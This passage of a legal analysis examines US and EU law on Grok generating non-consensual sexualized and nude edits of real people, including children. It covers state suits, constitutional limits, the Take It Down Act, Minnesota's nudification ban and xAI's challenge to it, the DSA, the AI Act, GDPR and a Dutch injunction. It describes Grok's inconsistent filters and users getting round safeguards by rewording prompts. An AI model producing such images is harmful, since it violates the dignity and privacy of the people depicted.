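Both states also want the companies to give up what they earned from the alleged violations. Nanguneri (2026), in *Oregon sues Musk company over tool on X*, writes that Oregon is asking for any profits from the tool. Those profits will be difficult to calculate because subscriptions to X and Grok cover many features. A court would have to estimate how many people subscribed for image editing, and how many of those would not have subscribed if they had known how it worked. The paywall makes the estimate easier for the period after 9 January.

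The people in the pictures might receive little of this money. Penalties normally go to the state. Virginia is requesting restitution for consumers, such as people who paid for a service after hearing false promises about its safety. A woman who never used X or Grok, but whose photograph someone else uploaded, may not count as a consumer of either. She would need to bring her own suit or be part of one of the class actions.

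A court order could do more for her. Virginia and Oregon both want their courts to forbid further violations. Shortly before Virginia filed its complaint, its investigators got inconsistent results from Grok's filters, which supports the state's argument that the problem is continuing. The value of an order would depend on its wording. If it only told xAI to stop misleading consumers, the company might be able to comply by promising less. Requiring xAI to make Grok refuse revealing edits of real people would change what the software does, but no filter stops everything, so a judge would have to decide how many failures violated the order.

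## Can American lawmakers ban the output or the tool that makes it?

American lawmakers can ban most of the worst output, and they banned sexual images of real children long ago. In 2025 Congress made it a federal crime to publish sexual fakes of adults without their consent. Minnesota went further in 2026 and banned companies from offering tools that make such fakes, but a federal appeals court suspended that law two months after it took effect. The First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, limits what any of these laws can ban.

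### Sexual images of real and invented children

The Supreme Court held in *New York v. Ferber* (1982) that the First Amendment does not protect child pornography, the traditional American legal term for CSAM. Its main reason was that making the pictures requires abusing a child, and circulating them harms the child again. Lawmakers can also ban obscene material of any kind under *Miller v. California* (1973), but the test is harder to meet. The work as a whole must appeal to a prurient interest in sex, show sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and lack serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

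In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on any image that "appears to be" of a minor in a sexual act, including computer-made images that involve no real child. The government had argued that such images feed abusers' desires, help them seduce children, and would let people caught with real abuse photographs claim that a computer had made them. The Court held that making a wholly invented image harms no child, so the reasoning in *Ferber* did not apply, and that the government cannot ban lawful pictures just because they are hard to tell from unlawful ones. An invented image is still illegal if it is obscene.

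The government's worry about proof was mostly hypothetical in 2002, when computers could rarely produce a convincing photograph of a person. Justice Clarence Thomas, who agreed with the result, wrote that the outcome might change if technology made it impossible to prosecute people over real images. Today's image generators have brought this much closer, but only the Supreme Court can overrule the decision.

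#### Altered photographs

The Court did not rule in *Ashcroft* on altered photographs of real children, because nobody had challenged that part of the statute. It did say that these pictures "implicate the interests of real children", which places them closer to *Ferber*. Appeals courts have since upheld bans on them, but for different reasons. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, held in *United States v. Mecham* (2020) that the First Amendment does not protect such pictures at all.

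The Eighth Circuit, which covers Minnesota, had been more cautious in *United States v. Anderson* (2014). The defendant had put a girl's face on a picture of adults having sex. Because nobody had sexually abused a child to make the picture, the judges treated it as speech that the government needed a very good reason to punish. They found that the government had such a reason and upheld the conviction. The typical Grok image of a child also combines a real face with a false body, so a law aimed at those images should survive under either approach.

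The best-known ruling on wholly AI-made images is *United States v. Anderegg* (2025). Prosecutors accused a Wisconsin man of using Stable Diffusion to make thousands of sexual images of invented children, and of sending some to a 15-year-old boy. A federal judge dismissed the charge of possessing obscene images because *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), a Supreme Court decision, protects the possession of obscene material at home. The charges of producing and distributing the images went ahead, and the government appealed the dismissal. That protection would probably not extend to someone who had altered a real child's photograph, since the Supreme Court has allowed states to punish even private possession of child pornography.

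| Image | Can American law forbid it? |
|---|---|
| Photograph of a real child's abuse | Yes, including private possession |
| Real child's photograph, altered to be sexual | Yes in the appeals courts that have ruled, though their reasons differ |
| Invented child, obscene | Yes for making and sharing; private possession is disputed |
| Invented child, not obscene | No, under *Ashcroft* |
| Realistic nude fake of a real adult | Probably, if the law is narrow |
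| Real adult shown in a bikini | Unclear |

The entry for nude fakes of adults rests partly on rulings about real photographs. In *State v. Casillas* (2020), for example, Minnesota's supreme court upheld a ban on sharing intimate images without consent. The court found that the ban passed strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test, which requires a law to serve a compelling interest and restrict no more speech than necessary. Unlike a real photograph, a fake reveals no private fact, but it can do similar damage to the person's dignity and reputation, and lawmakers have long been able to punish damaging falsehoods about individuals.

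### The Take It Down Act

President Trump signed the Take It Down Act in May 2025. It makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person online without consent, whether the image is real or fake. To convict someone over a fake of an adult, prosecutors must also prove that

- the person had not voluntarily exposed what the picture shows in a public or commercial setting;
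- the picture does not concern a matter of public interest;
- the defendant meant to cause harm, or the publication did cause harm.

The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the person shown is a minor. The Act also punishes threats to publish.

Its definitions leave out many of the pictures that Grok made. An intimate image must show sexual activity, sexual fluid on the person, or uncovered genitals, anus, pubic area or female nipples, so an ordinary edit that puts someone in a bikini does not count. A reasonable viewer must also be unable to tell a fake from an authentic picture. A defendant could argue, as xAI has in London, that nobody would have believed the picture was real.

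#### Publishing and making

The criminal part of the Act covers publishing an image, not making or keeping one. A man who uses an app to undress a colleague in a photograph and keeps the result on his phone has not broken this law, even though he could share the picture at any moment.

If he makes the same request in a public reply on X, Grok's account posts the picture for him. Prosecutors could argue that he caused the publication, since federal law generally treats a person who willfully causes a crime as if he had committed it. The argument seems sound if he knows that Grok answers in public. It is harder to say that xAI knowingly published the picture if no employee saw it.

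Since 19 May 2026, the other half of the Act has required platforms to remove reported images within 48 hours. The Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, enforces this duty and can seek penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. The duty applies to services that mainly provide a forum for material from users. X clearly qualifies, but Grok's own app might not, because its main purpose is to generate material.

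Removal can come too late, because a popular post can reach most of its viewers in less than 48 hours. The duty also puts lawful speech at risk. The Act protects a platform that removes a lawful picture in good faith and does not require it to hear from the person who posted it, so a company's safest course is to remove almost anything someone reports.

Early evidence suggests that much of the abuse continues despite bans on sharing. Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026) found no fall in activity on three forums after new United States regulation. This does not rule out an effect on casual users of X, because forum members who have sought out such material may be the people a new law is least likely to deter.

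#### Bills in Congress

The DEFIANCE Act would let people shown in sexual fakes sue for at least $150,000 in federal court. The Senate passed it without opposition in January 2026, during the outcry over Grok, and sent it to the House. An earlier version passed the Senate in 2024 but lapsed because the House never voted on it. The bill covers some people who make a fake, as well as those who share one, so it would partly fill the gap left by the word "publish". But it requires proof of what the defendant knew, which makes it easier to use against the person who asked for the picture than against the company whose software made it.

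Other bills target companies more directly. The AI LEAD Act, introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and create a federal claim for defective design. That would resolve one of the main uncertainties in the suits against xAI, in the plaintiffs' favor. The NO FAKES Act would give people a right to control realistic digital copies of their face and voice, whether or not the copies are sexual.

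### Minnesota's ban on the tool

Minnesota already had a law against sharing sexual deepfakes. The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 58--H.F.No. 1370*, passed in 2023, made it a crime and gave victims a right to sue. Supporters of the new law wanted to stop people from making the images at all. In February 2026 three women told a state House committee that a man they knew and trusted had made sexual fakes of them and dozens of others. One of them, Jessica Guistolise, testified that he had used a family photograph from her private Facebook account. She does not know where the images are now. A law against sharing does little for someone in her position unless she can prove that he shared them.

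Minnesota legislators approved the state's ban on AI nudification in the spring by 197 votes to one across both chambers, according to *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). The governor signed it on 7 May, and it took effect on 1 August.

#### What it forbids

The text is in the Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606*. Anyone who owns or controls a website, app or other software must not let a user nudify an image with it, or nudify one on the user's behalf. Nobody may advertise such a service either. To "nudify" means to alter or generate a picture so that

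1. it shows an intimate part that the original picture of an identifiable person did not show, and
2. a reasonable person would believe that the intimate part belongs to that person.

Minnesota's law takes its definition of "intimate part" from the state's criminal code, which lists the genital area, groin, inner thigh, buttocks and breast. That is much broader than the federal definition. A realistic edit that replaces a woman's dress with a bikini will usually show her inner thighs, so Minnesota's law probably covers the most common kind of Grok image, which the Take It Down Act does not cover.

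The law exempts software that requires substantial technical or artistic skill from the user. The exemption is meant to spare traditional photo editors, but Adobe's Photoshop, for example, now includes an AI feature that fills in part of a picture from a written description. The same program might therefore be exempt when a customer paints by hand and forbidden when she types a request.

A person shown in an image can sue the company for up to three times her actual losses, plus punitive damages. The attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for "each unlawful access, download, or use". The money goes towards services for crime victims, though lawmakers revised the arrangements for this later in the session (Davis and Pampuch, 2026, *Nudification technology*).

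Minnesota's ban does not punish the user, but the Legislature's *SF 5271* (2026), a bill published the day after the governor signed the ban, would make it a crime to nudify another person's image.

### xAI's challenge and the state's replies

xAI sued Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, on 27 July. It accepts that the state has a legitimate interest in stopping people from spreading fake nudes of others without consent, but argues that this law forbids too much else. The state's fullest answer is the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), filed in August.

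#### Is a ban on a tool a ban on speech?

The state's lawyers say the law regulates conduct, namely whether software can have a certain feature. They compare it to rules against devices that break digital locks, and to a case about computer code for 3D-printed guns. They argue that the users are speaking, not xAI, and that Grok merely helps them. If the court agrees, the law needs to pass only intermediate scrutiny, a milder test that requires it to serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary.

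xAI answers that the law is based on content and must pass strict scrutiny. This looks like the better reading of the text. Nobody can tell whether Grok has broken the law without looking at what the picture shows, since the same tool may turn a dress into a coat but not into a bikini. A 3D-printed gun can injure someone whatever anyone thinks of it, while a picture has its effect on the people who see it. However, a law can be based on content and still survive, as the one in *Casillas* did.

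The state's argument could also hurt others who are suing xAI. The state's lawyers write that helping users to generate content "is all that Grok Imagine does". Ashley St. Clair and the City of Baltimore say almost the opposite, that Grok creates the images, and they need that to be true to get past Section 230. xAI also weakens its own claim to free speech the more it presents the images as its users' speech.

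#### Overbreadth

Courts can strike down a whole law as overbroad if it forbids a great deal of protected speech, even when some of what it forbids is plainly unprotected. xAI has to show that the ban's unconstitutional applications are substantial compared with its legitimate ones, and it points to several kinds of lawful pictures.

**Pictures without nudity.** xAI objects that the definition of "intimate part" covers areas of the body people routinely show in public. The state replies that the law protects a person's choice of what to reveal. A swimmer who poses in a Speedo has made that choice, but someone photographed in full clothing has not chosen to appear in one. This argument explains well why a bikini edit can be harmful, but less well why the law should forbid an edit that puts a man in running shorts that show his inner thighs.

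The law has no exception for consensual edits. Fortune (2026) reports xAI's complaint that the law covers even pictures that people make of themselves. According to the state, an adult who wants a nude picture can take one. That answer works when an ordinary photograph is enough, but not for someone who wants to see how her body might look after surgery, or for an artist whose model has agreed to an invented scene. A better reason to leave out the exception is that software cannot detect consent.

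xAI's example of satire is a picture of a male politician turned into a shirtless strongman. The state's lawyers give two answers that do not fit together well. They first write that people can make such a picture with a manual tool, which implies that Grok may not make it. They then write that the law fully exempts parody, because a reasonable viewer would not believe a parody was real. A cartoonish strongman would pass that test, but a photorealistic one might not, even if everyone understood the joke.

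The state's argument about proportion is stronger. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion* (2026) notes that xAI's complaint describes teachers who use Grok to make dinosaur coloring pages, but the ban does not cover pictures of dinosaurs. xAI counts the abuse it reports but has given no figures for how many lawful pictures the law would block.

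The state's argument is weaker when it cites *Ferber* to claim that AI-made pornographic images of children have no constitutional protection. *Ferber* was about images of real children, and *Ashcroft* protects some images of invented ones. The mistake may not matter much here, because the ban applies only to images of identifiable people.

#### The size of the fines

The law does not require the attorney general to prove that a company knew about an image, and it has no safe harbor for companies that try in good faith to prevent abuse. xAI calculates that 100,000 images could cost it

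100,000 × $500,000 = $50 billion

That is the maximum, and a court could impose far less. But even a company with a good filter could face large penalties. Suppose Minnesotans send a service 10,000 image requests a day, 3% of them forbidden, and its filter catches 99% of those. Three forbidden images a day would get through, and the maximum penalty for a year of them would be about $550 million. According to the state's lawyers, SpaceX has set aside a similar amount, over half a billion dollars, for potential losses from lawsuits over Grok and other claims.

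The state replies that xAI can identify and count illegal uses of Grok, so the company cannot claim to be unaware of them. That is a fair answer for a company whose tool complies with most such requests, but it does not address a company that has done nearly everything it can and still lets through three images a day. Lawmakers could meet that objection and keep the ban, for instance by reducing the penalty for companies that pass an independent test.

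#### Whether narrower laws would do

Under strict scrutiny, the state must show that a less restrictive law would not work as well. xAI names two alternatives, Minnesota's 2023 law on sexual deepfakes and the Take It Down Act. The state's lawyers answer that both laws deal with an image only after someone has made it, instead of preventing it from being made. A victim has to find the image before she can ask for its removal, and more than half of victims do not know who made it.

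This is probably the state's strongest argument, and Cuevas and Ribeiro's findings give it some support. It would be stronger if the ban covered only nudity and explicit sexual content, where the harm is greatest and the lawful uses are fewest. On MPR News' *Minnesota Now with Nina Moini* (2026), First Amendment scholar Jeff Kosseff said Minnesota probably had a better case than California, which lost most of its election deepfake law in court. Courts protect political speech more strongly than almost any other kind.

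### The rulings so far

No judge has yet decided whether the ban is constitutional. The rulings concern only whether Minnesota can enforce it in the meantime.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 31 July | District court | No temporary restraining order |
| 4 September | District court | No preliminary injunction |
| By 9 September | District court | No injunction during the appeal |
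| 2 October | Eighth Circuit | Injunction during the appeal |

xAI asked for emergency relief three days before the law took effect. Judge Donovan Frank (2026), in *Order*, refused it because the company had waited almost three months after the governor signed the law, which suggested that the harm was not immediate. On 4 September he refused a longer injunction for much the same reason. A company seeking one has to show that it will probably suffer irreparable harm, meaning harm that money cannot put right later. Frank concluded that xAI had not done so. He wrote that the constitutional issues "are complex" and left them for later in the case, as MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) reports. A few days later he also declined to suspend the law during xAI's appeal, according to Miller (2026), in *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI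 'nudify' law during appeal*.

The Eighth Circuit then paused the ban during xAI's appeal, which Frank had refused to do. Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) reports that the order was one sentence long and gave no reasons. Judges who grant such a request normally think the appeal has a reasonable chance of success, so the order is a mildly bad sign for the state. It is also somewhat surprising, because in February the same court let Minnesota keep enforcing a law on election deepfakes. The court did so because a legislator had waited 16 months to seek an injunction, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). The judges may have thought that three months was a much more excusable delay, or that fines of $500,000 made this case more urgent.

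No decision on the appeal itself appears to have followed by early December. Even if xAI wins it, the result may only be a longer suspension. The state has also asked Frank to dismiss the whole case. Several questions are therefore open:

- whether offering an image generator is speech, and if so, whose;
- whether a state can forbid realistic bikini edits as well as nude ones;
- whether a ban without an exception for consent is too broad;
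- whether Section 230 protects a company from penalties under such a law.

xAI's suit relies on the First Amendment alone, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, so this case may never answer the question about Section 230. Minnesota's law expressly leaves that statute's protections unchanged, which means that xAI could still raise them if somebody sued it for damages.

The suspension may also protect only xAI, which originally asked the court to stop enforcement against itself, not against every company that offers such a tool. Ellison is the only defendant, and an order against an attorney general does not usually prevent private people from suing, so a Minnesotan whose picture Grok altered to show her undressed might still be able to bring her own case.

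### How Grok changed in Minnesota

While the law was in force, xAI ran a more restricted version of Grok for users in Minnesota. It told the court that it had disabled nudification there and added location-based controls (Ticong, 2026, *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok*). It also reported that its moderation of image-editing prompts from the state had risen by more than 10%.

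That last figure is hard to interpret. If Grok had been blocking 50 of every 1,000 editing prompts, a 10% rise would mean five more. Some of the extra refusals were presumably for edits that the law forbids, and others for harmless edits that xAI blocked to be safe. Only refusals of harmless edits support xAI's claim that the ban suppresses lawful speech, and the company has not separated the two. The description of the changes also comes from xAI itself, and no outside group has published a test comparing Grok in Minnesota with Grok elsewhere.

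In its appeal, xAI says that Grok Imagine has "rigorous protections" against nudified or sexualized images of real people, as quoted in MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). But if those protections had already blocked everything the law forbids, xAI would have had nothing to disable in Minnesota. The most likely explanation is that its ordinary rules still allowed some revealing edits, such as swimwear, that the state's wider definition covers.

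The changes also weakened xAI's request for an injunction. Because xAI had already adapted Grok, it had a harder time arguing that fines were about to ruin it, and the state's lawyers cited its ability to switch off the feature as proof that the ban was narrow. The attorney general cannot enforce the law against xAI for now, so the company can decide whether Minnesotans keep the stricter version of Grok.

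## What does European Union law demand of the developer and the platform?

European Union law places duties on xAI and X that apply whether or not a victim sues. X must identify and reduce the dangers its service creates. Since 2 December 2026, xAI has also had to keep Grok from readily making nude pictures of real people without their consent. No EU regulator appears to have fined either company over Grok's images. In March, a Dutch court ordered both companies to stop, which is the firmest action so far.

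| Law | Who has duties | Main duty | Most it can cost a large company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act (DSA) | Very large platforms | Assess and reduce systemic risks | 6% of worldwide annual turnover |
| AI Act | Developers and professional users of AI | Do not offer or use nudification systems | €35 million or 7% of turnover, whichever is higher |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Whoever decides how and why to use personal data | Have a lawful reason and build in protection | €20 million or 4% of turnover, whichever is higher, plus compensation |
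| Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers and importers | Compensate people whom a defective product injures | Compensation, with no fine |

### The duty to look for risks

The DSA sets its strictest rules for platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and X is one of them. *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* (Bellissens, 2026) explains that Articles 34 and 35 oblige X to assess and mitigate the systemic risks of its services. Systemic risks come from how a service works or how large numbers of people use it, rather than from a single bad post. The statute's examples include the spread of illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to children.

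A platform must repeat this assessment every year and before it launches any feature likely to have a critical impact on the risks. Its countermeasures must be reasonable, proportionate and effective, so the law does not require it to prevent every abuse.

Before X put an edit button on its users' photographs, it should therefore have asked how strangers would use the button and whom that would hurt, and chosen precautions to match those risks. X can break this duty even if no court rules a particular picture illegal. That makes the DSA better suited than most laws to dealing with bikini edits, which may be lawful individually but can still create a risk of gender-based violence when a platform publishes them in bulk.

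#### The Commission's investigation

The European Commission, which enforces these rules, ordered X on 8 January 2026 to keep all its internal documents and data about Grok until the end of the year. The order protects the kind of records that could show what the company knew before the launch, though the Commission did not accuse X of anything in it. The order expires in a few weeks unless the Commission extends it.

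On 26 January the Commission opened a formal investigation. According to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), it mainly concerns whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to the platform, and whether X sent the Commission a separate risk report before doing so. The Commission added that the risks "seem to have materialised". It also widened an older case about the software that recommends posts on X, which now relies on Grok. Opening proceedings does not prejudge their outcome, and Ireland's media regulator is assisting, according to The Brussels Times' *EU opens fresh probe into X over sexually explicit images*.

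The Commission could prove a breach much more easily over the missing report than over X's precautions. It can check its files to see whether X sent a report, although X could argue that the new feature was not important enough to require one. Whether the precautions were adequate is a matter of judgment, and X can point to the restrictions it introduced in January.

The Commission does not appear to have issued preliminary findings on Grok, which would set out what it thinks the company did wrong. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) describes the next steps in a case about scam advertisements. The company can examine the Commission's file and reply in writing, and a board of national regulators gives its view. The Commission can decide that the company broke the law and fine it only after these steps.

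The Commission took about 31 months to reach preliminary findings on the advertisements in its case against Meta, which it opened in April 2024. At that pace, X would receive such findings on Grok in August 2028. The Commission can order interim measures sooner if users face serious harm, but X's January restrictions probably made such an order harder to justify.

The maximum fine is 6% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover. Since X now belongs to SpaceX, the companies and the Commission may well disagree about whose turnover counts.

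#### The €120 million fine

The Commission had already fined X €120 million in December 2025, but for its blue checkmarks, its archive of advertisements and its refusal to give researchers access to data, not for Grok's output. According to *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026), regulators considered the checkmarks deceptive because they could expose users to scams.

X has asked the EU's General Court to annul the fine, and in September the United States Justice Department applied to support X's case. The department argues that the Commission is trying to regulate American companies outside its jurisdiction. If the court agreed, X could use the same argument against a fine over Grok.

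### Is Grok part of X?

Vergnolle found that none of the three annual risk reports X has filed mentioned Grok as a risk. One report called CSAM a "highly adversarial area" but rated its spread on X as a low risk, on the ground that the company had it under control. The reports treated protecting minors mainly as a matter of checking users' ages and limiting children's access. That approach overlooks a child who has no account but whose photograph someone else posts.

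Whether X had to assess Grok depends on how the two are connected. The DSA covers a platform's "related systems" as well as the service itself, which matters because X could say that Grok is a separate product from a separate company. Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links and concluded that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system. X should have assessed it in either case.

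That conclusion is convincing for the Grok account that replies to posts and for the edit button, which people use within X, but less so for Grok's own website and app, which people can use without opening X. AI Forensics found the most explicit material on the website and app, so the DSA's risk duties may not cover the worst of Grok's output. Bellissens treats both X and Grok as subject to the DSA. The Commission's case is narrower. It concerns X's decision to add Grok's functions to the platform, so the Commission can avoid ruling on Grok as a whole.

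X would also have a weak defence if it argued that its annual reports came too early to cover an image editor it launched in December 2025. Grok was making pictures on X well before then, and users were already getting it to undress women in May 2025. The DSA also requires a separate assessment before launch, because new features can arrive between annual reports.

### The AI Act's ban on nudification systems

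The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It already banned a short list of uses, and European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two more from 2 December. Nobody may place on the market, put into service or use an AI system that

- makes realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent to that particular creation;
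- makes CSAM, as an earlier EU directive defines it.

The CSAM ban covers wholly synthetic material. It therefore reaches realistic sexual images of invented children, some of which the United States Constitution protects.

#### Purpose-built tools and general-purpose assistants

The ban applies to both the developer and the platform, but under different conditions. It covers any system intended to make the forbidden material. A developer of an app for intimate pictures can stay within the law only if it reliably collects proof that the person shown has agreed.

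For any other system, such as a general-purpose assistant, a regulator has to show three things:

1. The forbidden output is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of how the system works.
2. Users can obtain it without significant technical modification.
3. The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

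In January 2026 Grok would probably have failed this test when it produced actual nudity, because it did so in response to plain requests and rival assistants refused comparable ones. But the ban does not apply to what Grok did before December 2026. A regulator would have to test the current version, which xAI says it has tightened.

An assistant that passes the test stays legal even if it occasionally produces a forbidden picture. *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), by INHOPE, an international network of hotlines that handle reports of abuse material, stresses that the rule does not ban all image generators.

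#### The pictures it leaves out

Most bikini edits fall outside the ban. The regulation's explanatory recitals list the intimate parts as the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts, nipples or areolae, and expressly exclude realistic, partly nude pictures that reveal none of these. The new ban would therefore have missed many of the pictures that caused the outcry over Grok, although it would cover a bikini edit that exposed the buttocks. Minnesota's suspended law is much broader because it also covers the inner thigh.

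The ban also does not cover cartoonish or physically impossible bodies. But a picture counts if it shows the person's face, voice or body credibly, even if the setting is absurd or the body differs from the person's real one. Under EU law, that would weaken xAI's defense against Jess Asato in London, that the pictures of her were obviously fake, because a face that looks like hers on a believable body could be enough.

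Editing an existing intimate picture, such as by brightening it or changing its background, is allowed if the edit does not expose more of the body or change the sexual activity shown.

#### Which safeguards are enough

The recitals list measures a developer could use, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and generated images, limiting what users may do, detecting abuse and acting on complaints. None of these is compulsory. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. A developer must therefore be able to show that its safeguards work, and regulators are likely to base their expectations partly on how well rival assistants perform.

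A developer must plan for foreseeable attempts to get round its safeguards that require no significant technical change to the system. Rewording a request doesn't change the software, so xAI could not escape the ban merely by showing that users had worded their prompts cleverly. xAI must also take reasonable steps to close any workaround it learns of.

It is unclear how many failures the law tolerates. The binding article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the output, while the recital accepts a sufficient reduction. A filter that catches 99% of 30,000 forbidden requests a day still lets through 300. A regulator could call that reliable because so few requests succeed, or inadequate because 300 people a day may be harmed. The Commission published draft guidelines on 2 December and is taking comments until 8 January 2027, so developers have to comply before the guidelines are final.

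Developers can test for CSAM only where national law permits it. The regulation's own ban does not prevent legitimate testing, but developers must rely on defenses in each country's criminal law. A company allowed to test in one member state could therefore be prosecuted for the same test in another.

#### Users, enforcement and fines

The ban on use covers only what the AI Act calls deployers, and only when they intend to make the forbidden material. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes anyone using AI for personal, non-professional purposes. The ban would cover a business that makes fake nudes for customers, but probably not a man who makes one of a colleague for his own amusement, whose case is left to national criminal law.

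The Commission's AI Office would handle a case against Grok, because it has sole responsibility for assistants whose developer also made the underlying model and for AI systems built into very large platforms. Grok on X falls into both categories. National authorities are responsible for most other tools, including small nudification apps.

The AI Office can inspect a company's premises, demand access to its systems, order changes and take a system off the EU market. Before finding a breach, it has to send the company preliminary findings, as in a DSA case. When an AI system is part of a very large platform, officials are to look first at the platform's DSA risk assessment, so the gap in X's reports could matter in both kinds of proceedings.

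According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*, victims can complain to the authorities or enforce the ban directly in court, so they do not have to wait for the AI Office to act.

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. For large companies the higher figure applies, but for small and medium-sized ones it is the lower, as Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, points out. A small company with a turnover of €2 million could therefore be fined no more than

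7% × €2 million = €140,000

That may not deter a profitable nudification site whose operator is hard to find. The AI Office can impose much larger fines on a company such as xAI, but it has to take account of other fines for the same conduct, so a DSA fine and an AI Act fine would not simply be added together.

### Was a new ban necessary?

National governments added the ban in March 2026 to the Commission's November 2025 proposal to simplify the AI Act, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objects in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that lawmakers rushed the ban through by the wrong procedure, when the AI Act already had a regular process for reviewing its list of bans. It also complains that companies in the EU can still export the systems that the law forbids there.

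Vergnolle raises a different objection, that enforcing existing rules vigorously might do more good than adding new ones. The DSA already obliged X to deal with the risk that Grok created. If the Commission cannot enforce the DSA in a case involving CSAM, she argues, it has little hope of using it against less clear-cut harms such as disinformation.

Supporters reply that the older rules mostly deal with pictures after they exist. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that removing content once the harm is done is "not nearly enough". Michael McNamara, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators, said in the European Parliament's *AI Act* that these apps exist to humiliate and objectify people, overwhelmingly women. The regulation also states that developers needed to know exactly what they had to prevent.

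The ban does fill a gap, because the DSA's risk duties do not apply to a small nudification website and may not apply to Grok's own app. On X, however, Vergnolle's objection is strong. The DSA already required X to assess Grok and limit the harm, and its duties cover more than nudity. Yet more than ten months into the investigation, the Commission has announced no findings. The Commission will also enforce the new ban against Grok, so the ban alone will not make enforcement faster.

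NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU the day after the ban began. That is a poor early sign, though one day is too short to judge the law. The Commission has meanwhile used the DSA to ask Google, Apple and Meta what they are doing to keep such apps out of their stores, search results and social networks. Those companies are much easier to find than the people behind the sites, and they control much of the sites' access to an audience.

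### The Irish data protection inquiry

The GDPR protects information about identifiable people, including photographs of their faces, whether or not they are clothed. It therefore applies to the bikini edits that the AI Act leaves out. It also applies to pictures that users make in private on Grok's website or app.

In February 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened an inquiry into X's Irish company. The commission is X's lead data protection regulator for the whole EU because the platform has its European headquarters in Dublin. Besides the GDPR's general principles, such as fairness, the inquiry concerns three specific duties.

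Under the GDPR, a company needs one of six lawful bases to use personal data. The woman in the photograph has usually not consented, and the company's contract with the user who typed the request gives it no rights over her data. X would probably have to rely on its legitimate interests, which it must weigh against hers. Its interest in offering an image editor seems unlikely to outweigh her interest in not being undressed in an image.

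Data protection by design means building safeguards into a product from the start. American plaintiffs who allege a defective design try to prove a similar failure, but a regulator can enforce this duty without showing that anyone was injured. Regulators would ask what safeguards X could have built at the time and what they would have cost. A good example would be letting only the person who posted a photograph request edits to it.

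The inquiry also covers the impact assessment. A company must complete this written study of the dangers to people before it uses their personal data in a way likely to put them at high risk. If X never wrote one for the image editor, that alone could be a breach. Any assessment it did write should show whether anyone foresaw that users would use the editor to undress strangers in photos.

The companies may deny that they were responsible for the data. The GDPR places most duties on the controller, the party that decides why and how personal data is used. xAI argues in London, under similar British rules, that it did not determine what users typed. But a user chooses only the photograph and the request, while the company decides what the software does with them and whether to publish the result. EU courts have held that two parties can be controllers together, so the user's part in the decision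 does not necessarily excuse the company.

The inquiry does not appear to have led to a decision yet.

### The Dutch injunction

A Dutch court acted faster than any of these regulators. On 26 March 2026, the Amsterdam District Court ordered xAI and X to stop Grok from generating images that undress people. Jahangir (2026), in *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content*, calls it the first European ruling to impose a binding injunction on an AI image generator over non-consensual sexual content. Offlimits, a Dutch center of expertise on online sexual abuse, had sued because it thought regulators were moving too slowly.

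According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the order bars Grok from making or distributing sexual images that wholly or partly undress people living in the Netherlands without their explicit consent. The order also bars the companies from making, distributing or offering CSAM in the country. X may not offer Grok on its platform while Grok can still produce the forbidden images, and the companies must tell Offlimits in writing how they have complied.

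The Dutch order's phrase "partially or wholly stripped naked", as Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images* (2026) translates it, seems broader than the AI Act's list of intimate parts. Replacing a dress with a bikini arguably undresses someone in part, so the order may cover pictures that the EU's ban does not.

Each company that disobeys owes €100,000 a day and would reach the €10 million cap after 100 days. PPC Land's *Dutch court bans Grok from generating non consensual nude images* (2026) reports that the cap applies separately to each of the three defendants, which would bring their combined maximum to €30 million. The Observatory mentions only a single €10 million cap.

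X had announced its block on revealing edits ten weeks earlier, but the judge was not convinced the companies had done enough, according to The Record's *Dutch court threatens xAI with fines over Grok's nonconsensual nude images*. The Amsterdam District Court (2026) also cited CCDH's estimate of three million sexualized images, but its order concerns what Grok may do from now on and does not depend on an exact count of past images.

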